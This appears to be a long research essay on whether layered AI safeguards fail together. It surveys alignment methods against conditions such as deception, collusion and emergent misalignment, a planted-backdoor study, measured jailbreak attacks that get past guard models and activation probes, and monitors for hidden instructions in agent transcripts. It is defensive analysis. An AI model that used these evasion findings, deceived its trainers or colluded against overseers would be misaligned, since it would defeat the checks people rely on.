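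Every model in a benchmark receives the same text. Layers that read account records or the protected model's activations have different inputs, so these correlations apply mainly to guards and monitors that read the conversation.

Benchmarks also don't include an attacker who adapts to the guard. Someone who tests wordings on an openly published guard will send the ones that got through, and a second vendor's guard helps only if it blocks those wordings.

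Many of the models in these studies are also several generations old, including all three in the forecasting study. Tieman and Markou's set includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 and still shows excess shared failure.

Measuring misses on real safeguards, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for their stack of seven, avoids most of these problems. But even a measured correlation between two guards may not last if their makers used the same method to teach them what to refuse. Guards trained by two companies on entirely separate text could still share a weakness, because one kind of attack defeats that method wherever it is used.

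## Alignment methods and the conditions that defeat them

A training method can fail for reasons unrelated to who uses it or which text they train on. Dung and Mai have made the most complete attempt so far to work out which methods fail for the same reasons. They assess seven alignment methods, which are ways of making an AI system behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions that might make them fail. A condition counts against a method if it creates a "non-negligible chance" that the method fails to provide safety. They ran no experiments and based each entry in their table on an argument about how the method works.

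### Seven methods, seven conditions

The methods are:

- **human feedback** (RLHF), preference training with people as the judges;
- **AI feedback** (RLAIF), preference training with another AI system as the judge, following written principles;
- **weak-to-strong generalisation**, where a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels train a stronger model, in the hope that it will outdo its teacher;
- **debate**, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and training rewards the winner;
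- **representation engineering**, where researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it;
- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals;
- **iterated amplification**, where a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then trains a stronger system on the combined result and repeats the process.

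Seven conditions can defeat alignment methods. The first is that developers won't accept the "safety tax", Dung and Mai's term for a method's expense and lost performance. The second is that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The third is early deception, in which a model learns early in training to fake agreement with its developers' goals. The fourth is collusion, in which AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. The sixth is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The seventh is dangerous generalisation, in which a model that behaved well in training behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

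A cross means that the condition can defeat the method, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai found the case unclear.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
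| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

Dung and Mai sort the methods into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and share nearly all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but are so expensive that private developers, afraid of falling behind, probably won't use them. The third group is debate and representation engineering, which Dung and Mai call complementary because representation engineering works under most of the conditions that defeat debate, and debate works under early deception.

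Preckshot's block exercise, in which the analyst assumes a failure and checks what still works, shows how much each safeguard adds to a stack. This section leaves out cost because cost determines whether a developer uses a method at all.

| Methods in use | Conditions that defeat all of them |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, generalisation |
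| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong | the same five |
| Those three and representation engineering | early deception, generalisation |
| Those four and debate | generalisation |
| Those five and Scientist AI | none |

Tripling the number of cheap methods would not remove any condition from the list. The methods that would shorten it are mostly the hardest to add. Representation engineering can be applied to a finished model, but debate assumes that a system acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture and a new way of training. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on fitting debate into present-day training, and public money for the costly methods. They would often fund a method that fails under different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails under the same ones. They also suggest keeping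 some methods in reserve, so that if AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method designed to prevent that.

### One pipeline as a design basis

The cheap methods resemble each other because they all start from the same pretrained network. A developer pretrains this network on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and finally adjusts it with ratings. The three methods differ mainly in who supplies the ratings or labels. Each uses similar algorithms to turn that feedback into small changes to the pretrained weights.

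In the nuclear industry, the nearest thing to this pipeline is the design basis, the set of accidents and plant conditions that the safety systems must handle. Engineers derive the requirements for every protection channel from it. If it omits an accident, a digital channel and an analogue channel may both be unprepared for that accident, even if they have no part in common. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, therefore warns that diversity is "of limited value in protecting against requirements errors". The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on common-cause failure, IEC (2007), has a separate chapter on faults in the requirements, which covers deriving requirements from the design basis and using functional diversity.

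Industrial designers work from a list of accidents, and the equivalent for the alignment pipeline is a list of assumptions that could be false. Feedback training assumes that the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one and that good behaviour in training carries over to use. If either assumption is false, replacing a human judge with an AI system will probably not help, and neither will buying a guard model from another company that trains in the same way. The second company's separate data can fill gaps in the first company's examples, but it does not correct a false assumption about judging.

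Emergent misalignment shows how such a fault can stay hidden. The NRC describes latent design defects, which go undetected through rigorous development and testing until some event or plant condition triggers them in several redundant divisions at once. According to research by Wang and colleagues that Dung and Mai cite, emergent misalignment comes from internal representations of "evil" characters that a model learns in pretraining. Standard alignment training evidently doesn't remove these representations, and later narrow fine-tuning can activate them.

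Hubinger and colleagues give more direct evidence that the methods can fail together. They trained a model to have a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training did not remove it, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

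### How much weight the table can bear

Some entries rest on little evidence. Dung and Mai mark AI feedback as vulnerable to emergent misalignment, although they note that nobody outside the company knows whether the models in the original study were trained with it. They reason that AI feedback changes a model in much the same way as human feedback, which is a sensible but untested assumption.

The entry that matters most is debate's lack of a cross for early deception, because Dung and Mai's case for combining debate with representation engineering depends on it. They base this entry on mathematical results showing that honest strategies win under idealised conditions, and they write that debate can uncover deception "if successful". They hold other methods to a stricter standard, giving them a cross for a mere possibility of failure. If debate also got a cross for early deception, adding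 it to representation engineering would not remove any failure condition.

The choice of conditions also favours some methods. Hard judging and collusion mainly affect methods in which somebody gives feedback or AI systems check each other, so representation engineering avoids both almost by definition. The table has no column for representation engineering's own characteristic weakness, which is that a dangerous behaviour may have no stable internal pattern to find. Dung and Mai deliberately left out such specific weaknesses because they were looking for general ones that several methods might share, but the omission makes representation engineering look more robust than it is.

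Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent on iterated amplification. They write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table indicates that neither defeats the method. Their discussion is consistent with the text, since they name only debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. If the table is right, iterated amplification would complement representation engineering as effectively as debate does. If the text is right, it would add nothing, because both conditions that defeat representation engineering would also defeat iterated amplification.

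Dung and Mai are also inconsistent on two smaller points. They call capability growth a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. They first call dangerous generalisation the key weakness of representation engineering, but in the discussion they say the method is not vulnerable to it.

Publication did not resolve any of this. The version in the conference proceedings, dated 15 July 2026, has the same argument and table as the preprint of 13 October 2025, although the title on the proceedings page has "Alignment Mechanisms" in place of "Safety Mechanisms". The table's entries are therefore judgements from 2025, including the observation that nobody had yet trained a leading model by debate.

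Even a correct table would not give ρ. Suppose that a condition arises 10% of the time, and that each of two methods fails 1% of the time without it. Suppose also that the methods fail independently of each other, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. If each method fails 90% of the time under the condition, both fail together about 8.1% of the time overall, and ρ is about 0.8. If each fails only 10% of the time under the condition, both fail together about 0.11% of the time overall, and ρ is about 0.04. The table would show the same two crosses in both cases, because a 10% chance of failure is not negligible either. The failure rates under each condition form a difficulty function, with conditions in place of inputs. Dung and Mai have identified which conditions are hard but have not estimated how hard they are.

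The conditions may also occur together. Debate and representation engineering can compensate for each other's failure if a model is deceptive or if models collude, but not if both happen. A model that hides its goals from its trainers seems quite likely to collude with a copy of itself.

Finally, most of these methods do not create separate channels. Human feedback and AI feedback adjust the same weights, so a model trained with both still has only one trained refusal, and later training can undo earlier training. Dung and Mai worry, for instance, that combining representation engineering with further training could teach a model to deceive more skilfully. They set aside protections outside the model, such as monitoring, but consider them promising additions. The table therefore omits external classifiers and probes, though a classifier's developer may well have trained it by one of the same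 methods.

### The case against more layers

If similar methods add so little, a developer might do better to spend the same effort on one good protection. Delaney (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that this is sometimes true. A capable attacker can probe each layer and attack its weakest point, so no number of consumer-grade firewalls will stop a state's hackers. Layers also interact, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes the whole system harder to reason about. Some protections are also worth far more than others. Delaney suggests that faster vaccine approval might have been a better investment early in the Covid pandemic than the many partial measures.

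The commenter zeshen replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, and that they don't use extra layers as a reason to make each one weaker. Delaney answered that limited resources still force a choice between more layers and stronger ones.

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, worked out a simple model of that choice for computer security. In his model, the price of a defence rises steeply as its failure rate p approaches that of the best defence available. If n defences each fail with probability p, and a factor f expresses how much more often they fail together than independent ones would, the chance that an attacker gets past all of them is

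P(all fail) = fⁿ⁻¹ · pⁿ

Suppose the best available defence fails 1% of the time, and the whole budget buys one defence that fails 2% of the time. Under Lohn's pricing, the same budget could instead buy two defences that each fail 3% of the time, three that each fail 4%, and so on. The last column uses f = 10, which is roughly the effect of ρ = 0.5 on two layers that each miss 5%.

| Layers bought | Each fails | All fail, if independent | All fail, f = 10 |
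|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.006% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.63% |
| 6 | 7% | 0.00001% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 9% | under 0.000001% | 4.3% |

When the layers are this dependent, three or four work best, and eight weak ones do worse than a single strong one. Delaney is therefore right about large numbers of cheap, similar layers, but a few solid layers still do better than one. The exact figures depend on the assumed prices and on using the same f for every layer, a simplification Lohn also makes.

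Layers can also help by slowing an attacker down. In Lohn's second model the attacker can break every layer, and the defence works if breaking them all takes longer than the defender needs to find and expel the attacker. If the defender needs ten days and each layer takes two days to break, six layers are enough. A chatbot provider can find and expel attackers by monitoring accounts, since blocked attempts leave a record. Monitoring works less well against someone who practises on another company's open model or spreads attempts over many accounts, and it does little against a model that never shows its aims during training.

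Delaney's objection is strongest in that last case, where the AI system is itself the attacker, because such a system might deliberately cause several failure conditions. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a powerful enough system could break every defence at once, but argues that it would not know which defences its developers had installed. That advantage is shrinking, since developers now publish detailed descriptions of their safeguards and future models may well train on them. The essay also argues, more convincingly, that some safeguards limit what the system can do, for example by restricting its computing power, and so leave it less able to attack the others.

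For superhuman AI, Delaney would prefer one strong safety argument that people can check step by step to many vague ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed flaws. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe. Delaney also worries that researchers will build many small layers because the main problem, giving an AI system the right aims, looks too hard. The table partly supports this worry, because dangerous generalisation defeats six of the seven methods, including every one that developers can readily add today.

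## A seven-layer safeguard stack, measured

Dung and Mai's table is based on argument, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards, attacked it and counted the failures. Security guidance often recommends stacking safeguards on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed say in their preprint that nobody had measured whether this is true for any pair of safeguards around a language model.

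The stack protects Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model that anyone can download and run. Vicuna is small and easy to jailbreak, which suited the experiment because measuring whether two layers fail together requires some failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily.

The test used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request and each safeguard, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and make the model comply. Another language model then judged whether the answer was harmful. Each search ran three times, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. Because the search took account of each safeguard, this was a harder test than sending a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

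### Seven layers and one prompt

| Layer | What it senses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | how improbable the protected model finds the wording | blocks the prompt |
| Token-anomaly statistic | odd patterns on the surface of the text | blocks the prompt |
| Guard model | the meaning of the prompt and of the answer | blocks either one |
| Middle-layer probe | activations halfway through the protected model | blocks the prompt |
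| Early-layer probe | activations nearer the model's input | blocks the prompt |
| Refusal-priming prompt | nothing | adds a fixed instruction that makes refusal more likely |
| Perturbation aggregator | whether the model still complies when some characters change | returns an answer from the majority |

A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds for the filter, the statistic and both probes so that each would block 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions.

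In the nuclear catalogue's terms, the stack is a serious attempt at signal diversity, because its layers measure wording, meaning, the network's internal state and the stability of the answer. It also includes two pairs of similar layers, the two that examine the surface of the text and the two probes, so that Alotaibi and Ahmed could compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones. The token-anomaly statistic uses no neural network, so it should have been the most diverse of the seven layers if it were enough for mechanisms to look different.

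Unlike a reactor's pressure gauge and neutron detector, all the sensors in this stack start from the same text, which the attacker writes.

### Three ways to fail together

The obvious experiment is to attack each layer, list the harms that get through, and correlate the lists. An earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's own paper did this and described the result as safeguards failing on the same inputs. That was wrong, because the attacker uses a different prompt for each layer. They now separate three quantities, given shorter names here:

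- **co-vulnerability**: whether an attacker can obtain the same harmful answers past each layer, using whatever prompt works against that layer;
- **co-failure**: whether two layers miss the same prompt, which is what ρ means in the formula for two layers;
- **residual**: the proportion of harmful answers that an attacker obtains from the assembled stack.

Suppose an attacker wants ten harmful answers from a model protected by layers A and B. Attacking either layer alone yields the same five answers, so co-vulnerability is perfect, with a correlation of 1. But the attacker needed five prompts for A and a different five for B. If each layer blocks all the prompts that got past the other, none of the ten prompts defeats both layers, so there is no co-failure.

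The residual has to be measured by attacking the assembled stack, because neither result shows what happens when the attacker faces both layers at once. The attacker will look for prompts that pass both A and B, and might find one for all five harms or for none. The layers may also interfere with each other, since a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the next layer's input.

### A baseline with no safeguard

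Co-vulnerability has to be compared with a baseline. Some harmful answers are easier to get out of a model than others, and an attacker will tend to obtain the easy ones whichever layer is in the way. Attacks on different layers will therefore succeed on similar requests even if the layers have nothing in common. The search also involves chance, so two runs against the same target don't succeed on exactly the same requests.

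Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both effects by attacking Vicuna three times with no safeguard in place. The attack succeeded on about 74% of the requests. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Because the runs were this correlated without any safeguard, the correlation between two layers has to be clearly above 0.620 before it is evidence that the layers share a weakness.

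The seven layers form 21 pairs, and six of these include the guard model, which blocked nearly everything under this attack. Correlations among the other 15 pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Ten were below the baseline and five above it, the highest by 0.026. That excess is indistinguishable from noise, because the three baseline figures differ by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for one pair is 0.343 wide. With intervals that wide, the experiment can't rule out a moderate shared weakness.

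The two probes had the highest of the 15. They read the same network and were trained on the same examples, so an engineer would have predicted that they were the pair most likely to fail together.

The layers still did not fail independently. The 15 correlations averaged 0.585, where independence would give 0. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests succeeded more easily than others. A request's difficulty here corresponds to the difficulty function in the software experiments, with harmful requests in place of radar inputs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation fell by 71%, to 0.171. A second analysis, using a statistical model that gives each request its own difficulty, attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty.

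This explanation changes the remedy, though the joint failures are just as harmful. If two mechanisms shared a blind spot, a developer could replace one of them. If the protected model is easily made to give certain answers, the developer can train it on those requests or find a layer whose misses don't follow the model's weaknesses. The guard model was such a layer under this attack. Its correlations with the other six layers ranged from 0.014 to 0.110, on average 0.089 lower than difficulty alone would produce.

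The share that difficulty explains depends on the protected model. On Llama-2 it was 34%, but the measurements there are shaky. The attack on the bare model succeeded on only about 15 requests in 100, so different outcomes on a few requests could change a correlation a great deal. The three baseline figures were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.504, which no pair of layers exceeded, and the result seemed to confirm the one from Vicuna. After the third run, neither the 0.504 baseline nor that conclusion held. This kind of measurement therefore needs several baseline runs.

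### One strong layer, until the attack changed

The table shows the proportion of attempts that got a harmful answer from Vicuna with each layer used alone, under two automated attacks that work differently.

| Layer in place | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
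| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |

Under the first attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers made no detectable difference.

The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first, so it succeeded less often in most rows. The exception was the guard model, where the second attack's success rate was 19%, compared with 3% for the first. A smaller search can't explain a higher success rate, so the second attack must have produced prompts that this guard was worse at recognising.

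Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the guard is still useful, because about 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against it. But about 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard reduced the attack's success rate only from 22% to 19%. The refusal-priming prompt, a fixed piece of text that had done nothing against the first attack, reduced it to 7%. The comparison with the bare model slightly understates the layers' effect, because each attack on a safeguard continued from prompts that had already worked on the bare model. Even so, a developer who had tested only with the first attack would have kept the guard and discarded the layer that worked best against the second.

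A detector can score well in testing and still fail under attack, as the middle-layer probe did. Its AUROC on harmful and harmless prompts was 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. At its operating threshold, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts, and even the highest-scoring one was well below the threshold. The search had found wordings that still got the harmful answer but produced activations like those of a harmless prompt.

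The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.64, but it separated two collections of entirely harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.87. It had mostly learned to recognise the kind of text, so a designer would have been wrong to list it as a second sensor of harm.

These are simple probes on a small, old model. The activation classifiers around GPT-6 Astra may be much better, but this experiment did not test them. More generally, a detector's AUROC on unmodified prompts is weak evidence of how well it will catch prompts optimised against it.

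### The assembled stack

To measure co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from one run of every search (100 against each of the seven layers and 100 against the bare model) and sent them all to every layer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a ρ of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so both failed whenever the model did. A ρ that high would normally mean that one layer is useless as a backup for the other. The token-anomaly statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

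Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend sending the same prompts to the unprotected model as well. A layer whose failures exactly match the bare model's adds no protection. This check also exposes layers that block many prompts but add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the bare model anyway.

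To measure the residual, they attacked whole combinations of layers on Vicuna. The table's prediction counts a harmful request as getting through only if it got past every layer in the separate attacks.

| Layers in the stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
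| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, so the second layer added overhead but no measured protection. Six layers together did somewhat better than the best of the six alone. Adding those six to the guard model made no detectable difference.

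Every stack with the guard left out let through more than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which separate tests can't reveal. Chance in the search probably explains much of it. If two runs against the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.620, the formula for two layers predicts that both succeed on about 67% of requests. Three of the four pairs have predictions of 65% to 67%, which is what chance in two searches would give with no safeguards present. An attacker facing the pair needs only one search to succeed, so the rate returns to roughly 74%. For six layers, the prediction requires six separate searches to succeed, so it falls further.

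The layers interact, though. The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single layer had refused, and those prompts involved no search. Whatever the causes, a developer can't calculate the residual by attacking each layer separately.

On Llama-2, the seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts. The six layers without the guard let through 6.3%, and the refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so adding the other five layers to the prompt gave no benefit here either.

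These results come from two old seven-billion-parameter models, 100 single-message requests, and two automated attacks. Only one person, one of the researchers, checked the automated grading. The layers were mostly published methods at their usual settings, and the result may be different for safeguards that a large developer has trained against many kinds of attack. The method also works worst for good safeguards, where it would matter most. A correlation is undefined if one of the layers never fails, and the fewer failures there are, the less an experiment of this size can reveal about whether the layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this an open problem.

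### An opponent who adapts

A reactor's protection system also faces unknown demands, but accidents do not change in response to a new sensor. Engineers can therefore treat the mix of accidents as fixed, even if they know it only roughly. Attackers, by contrast, adapt to the safeguards they face.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, asked whether the theory of diverse software still holds despite this difference. Many security engineers thought probability had no place in their field because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini compared this with an older objection, that software failures are systematic and therefore not random. They argued that both objections are about the mechanism behind a failure, and that the system's owner still doesn't know when the next failure will come, even if an attacker knows what he intends to do.

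Littlewood and Strigini applied Littlewood and Miller's formula for two different methods to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Attacks replace inputs, and the mathematics is otherwise the same. Unlike the mixture of inputs, though, the mixture of attacks is "under the control of attackers". Once intruders find a hole, they may use it intensively until somebody closes it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore distinguish the time until the first successful new intrusion from the run of intrusions that can follow it.

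Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the comparison with redundant safety systems ends here, because the quantity being estimated changes with the attacker. That goes slightly too far, since the formula still holds for any given mixture of attacks. But a developer can't assume that last month's mixture, and the ρ measured on it, will also describe next month. Either way, Alotaibi and Ahmed's practical advice follows that developers should name the attacker whenever they report a diversity figure, and treat a figure from a weak attacker as an upper bound on the stack's diversity.

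Littlewood and Strigini's own remedy is to measure each detector separately on each type of attack. If Q_A|i and Q_B|i are the two miss rates on attacks of type i, and P(i) is that type's share of all attacks, then

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(i) · min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i)

because two detectors together can't miss more than the better one does. The guard model and the refusal-priming prompt can serve as an illustration, with the two automated attacks as the two types.

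| Layer | First attack | Second attack | Even mixture | Attacker picks the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 11% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 41% | 75% |
| Both together, at most | 3% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The average in the fourth column is the right figure if the attacks arrive in a fixed mixture, but if the attacker can choose among them, the right figure is the largest entry in the row. Judged by the largest entry, the two layers complement each other well, although the priming prompt looks worthless on its own.

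The numbers do not predict how this pair would perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed tuned the attacks to each layer separately, and the second attack had a small budget. The bound assumes that the layers don't interfere with each other. An attacker may also find a third method, which the table does not cover.

Littlewood and Strigini call choosing layers this way "tailored diversity": each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They contrast it with separation, which keeps the builders apart, and with forced diversity, which makes the builders use different methods in the hope that the weaknesses will differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers are forced diversity, since nobody selected them for their complementary results.

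How well these figures can be estimated depends on who is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini observe that vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, which allows some forecasting, while a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from. A developer can count the jailbreaks that circulate online and measure each layer against them, but it can't do this for a state laboratory that plans a single attempt.

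### Signals outside the prompt and the model

The attack got past most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers by changing the text they all measured. A sensor that measures something else should be harder to manipulate. The main candidates are an agent's tool use, an account's history, and a person's purchases.

The best evidence is on monitoring an agent's actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents working with tools. In some, the user spreads a harmful task over many requests that each look harmless. In others, an outsider has hidden an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. A language model acting as a monitor then scores how suspicious each transcript is.

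Pramod and colleagues varied what they asked the monitor to judge. One version scored the content of the conversation so far, and the other saw the same conversation but scored only the agent's latest action. The table gives the AUROC of each version, with the same model as the monitor in both.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful task spread over requests | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
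| The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

The content monitor did no better than guessing on hidden instructions because the agent reads the same malicious instructions in the harmful and harmless transcripts. The only difference is that it ignores them in the harmless ones. Even at its least sensitive setting, the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. The action monitor caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

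In the programming contests, changing the prompt was the least useful way to make two models' failures differ. Here, changing the instructions made a large difference because it changed what the monitor measured. Two guards with different instructions may therefore be worth having if one judges what somebody wrote and the other judges what the agent did.

Several things weaken the result. The same small open model wrote the agents' side of every transcript and made up the tools' replies, so no real tools ran. Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark does not show robustness against a deliberate adversary. The action monitors reacted partly to how harmful a conversation sounded. Most of the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On tasks spread over many requests, the action monitor in the table raised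 its first alarm at a useful moment in only 43% of harmful transcripts. In the rest, it mostly raised the alarm too early.

An attacker can reword a request endlessly, but the agent can only send stolen files to an outside address by making a tool call. Limits on tool permissions can block that call without a detector. Pramod and colleagues tested how well monitors judge tool use and did not test permissions.

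Account history lets a monitor connect requests that reveal little on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping a record of each simulated user's most suspicious past requests. The record raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 when a general language model was the judge, and from 0.76 to 0.79 when a guard model was. A user who adapts can still drive up false alarms.

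A text classifier selects the requests for such a record, so the record may omit harmful requests that the classifier scores as harmless. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes monitoring how a session develops, for instance whether a user keeps submitting variants of a refused request or switches abruptly from ordinary questions to requests for sensitive data. Searching for a jailbreak by trial and error tends to produce such repeated variants, unless the attacker has practised elsewhere.

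Other account signals don't depend on text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, according to the company, rival AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. A single prompt could look like an ordinary request for data analysis. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. A guard model that reads one conversation at a time receives none of that information, however well it is trained.

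This evidence comes from the company itself and concerns the copying of a model's abilities, not requests for dangerous help. Opponents also adapted to account signals. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the campaigns, the laboratory running that campaign moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But new accounts and payment cards take money and effort, which an attacker who only has to reword a prompt doesn't need to spend.

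Shared payment methods are the closest of these signals to a purchase record, but they show who pays for the AI service, not what that person does with the answers. Someone who wants to carry out a dangerous biology experiment also needs materials. A supplier that checks its orders sees what the customer wants delivered, regardless of how they worded their prompts to a chatbot. Measuring how often a supplier and a chatbot's safeguards would miss the same plan would require matching their records, which usually belong to different companies.

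A developer can start with data it already holds. It can take the accounts it has confirmed, by any means, as harmful, pick out those its text monitors missed, and count how many the payment, timing and address signals would have caught.

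## One usage policy behind every layer

A classifier can only catch the kinds of harm its developer taught it to recognise, and the developer usually takes those from its own usage policy. If that policy leaves out a danger, layers with different sensors, base models and builders may all miss it. The industrial equivalent is a fault in the requirements. Engineers sometimes protect against this by having separate groups write separate specifications, but AI developers rarely do.

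### From a list to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how a written policy becomes a set of safeguards. The process starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of content to block and content to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the blocked list covers content on acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on evading controls on Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals. The allowed list is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and batteries, as well as harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, which this classifier leaves to other layers.

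A language model that Anthropic trained to help with any request then writes questions for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases this material and wraps it in known jailbreaks. It uses the result, with a pool of ordinary harmless text, to train one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the answer as the model produces it.

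These layers work well against attacks on the harms they cover. In a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to break the system, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%.

The second generation changed what the classifiers read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question into pieces across a computer program, or had the model call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. The new classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, so a disguise has to work in both. The system also gained a probe on the protected model's activations. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did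 with each other. Signal diversity therefore helped even among layers built from one text. But the classifiers still learned from a constitution, and the probe learned from the same exchanges, with labels from another classifier trained that way.

Some guard models read the policy each time they judge a conversation. As *LPG* (2026) explains, a developer can change the rules for such a guard without retraining it, but the guard has to find the relevant clauses in a long document and apply them correctly. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version, giving a large model a short written description of what to flag, but their smaller trained classifiers resisted jailbreaks better.

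When guards read the policy at run time, an error in it is quicker to correct, but it still affects every guard that reads the same text. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether guards follow the policy they are given instead of what they learned about safety in training. This is a sensible requirement, but a guard that meets it perfectly will also miss whatever the policy omits.

### How a policy error reaches every layer

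One kind of error is omitting a harm from the text. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, is on none of the Convention's schedules. The Convention still covers chlorine because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose and uses the schedules mainly to organise inspections. Anthropic's printed list relies on the schedules. The instructions for its prompt classifier also mention "widespread harm via chemical weapons", but it is unclear whether those words or the training examples would decide a case outside the schedules. The list is only a research example, and Anthropic's lists for real products may be more complete.

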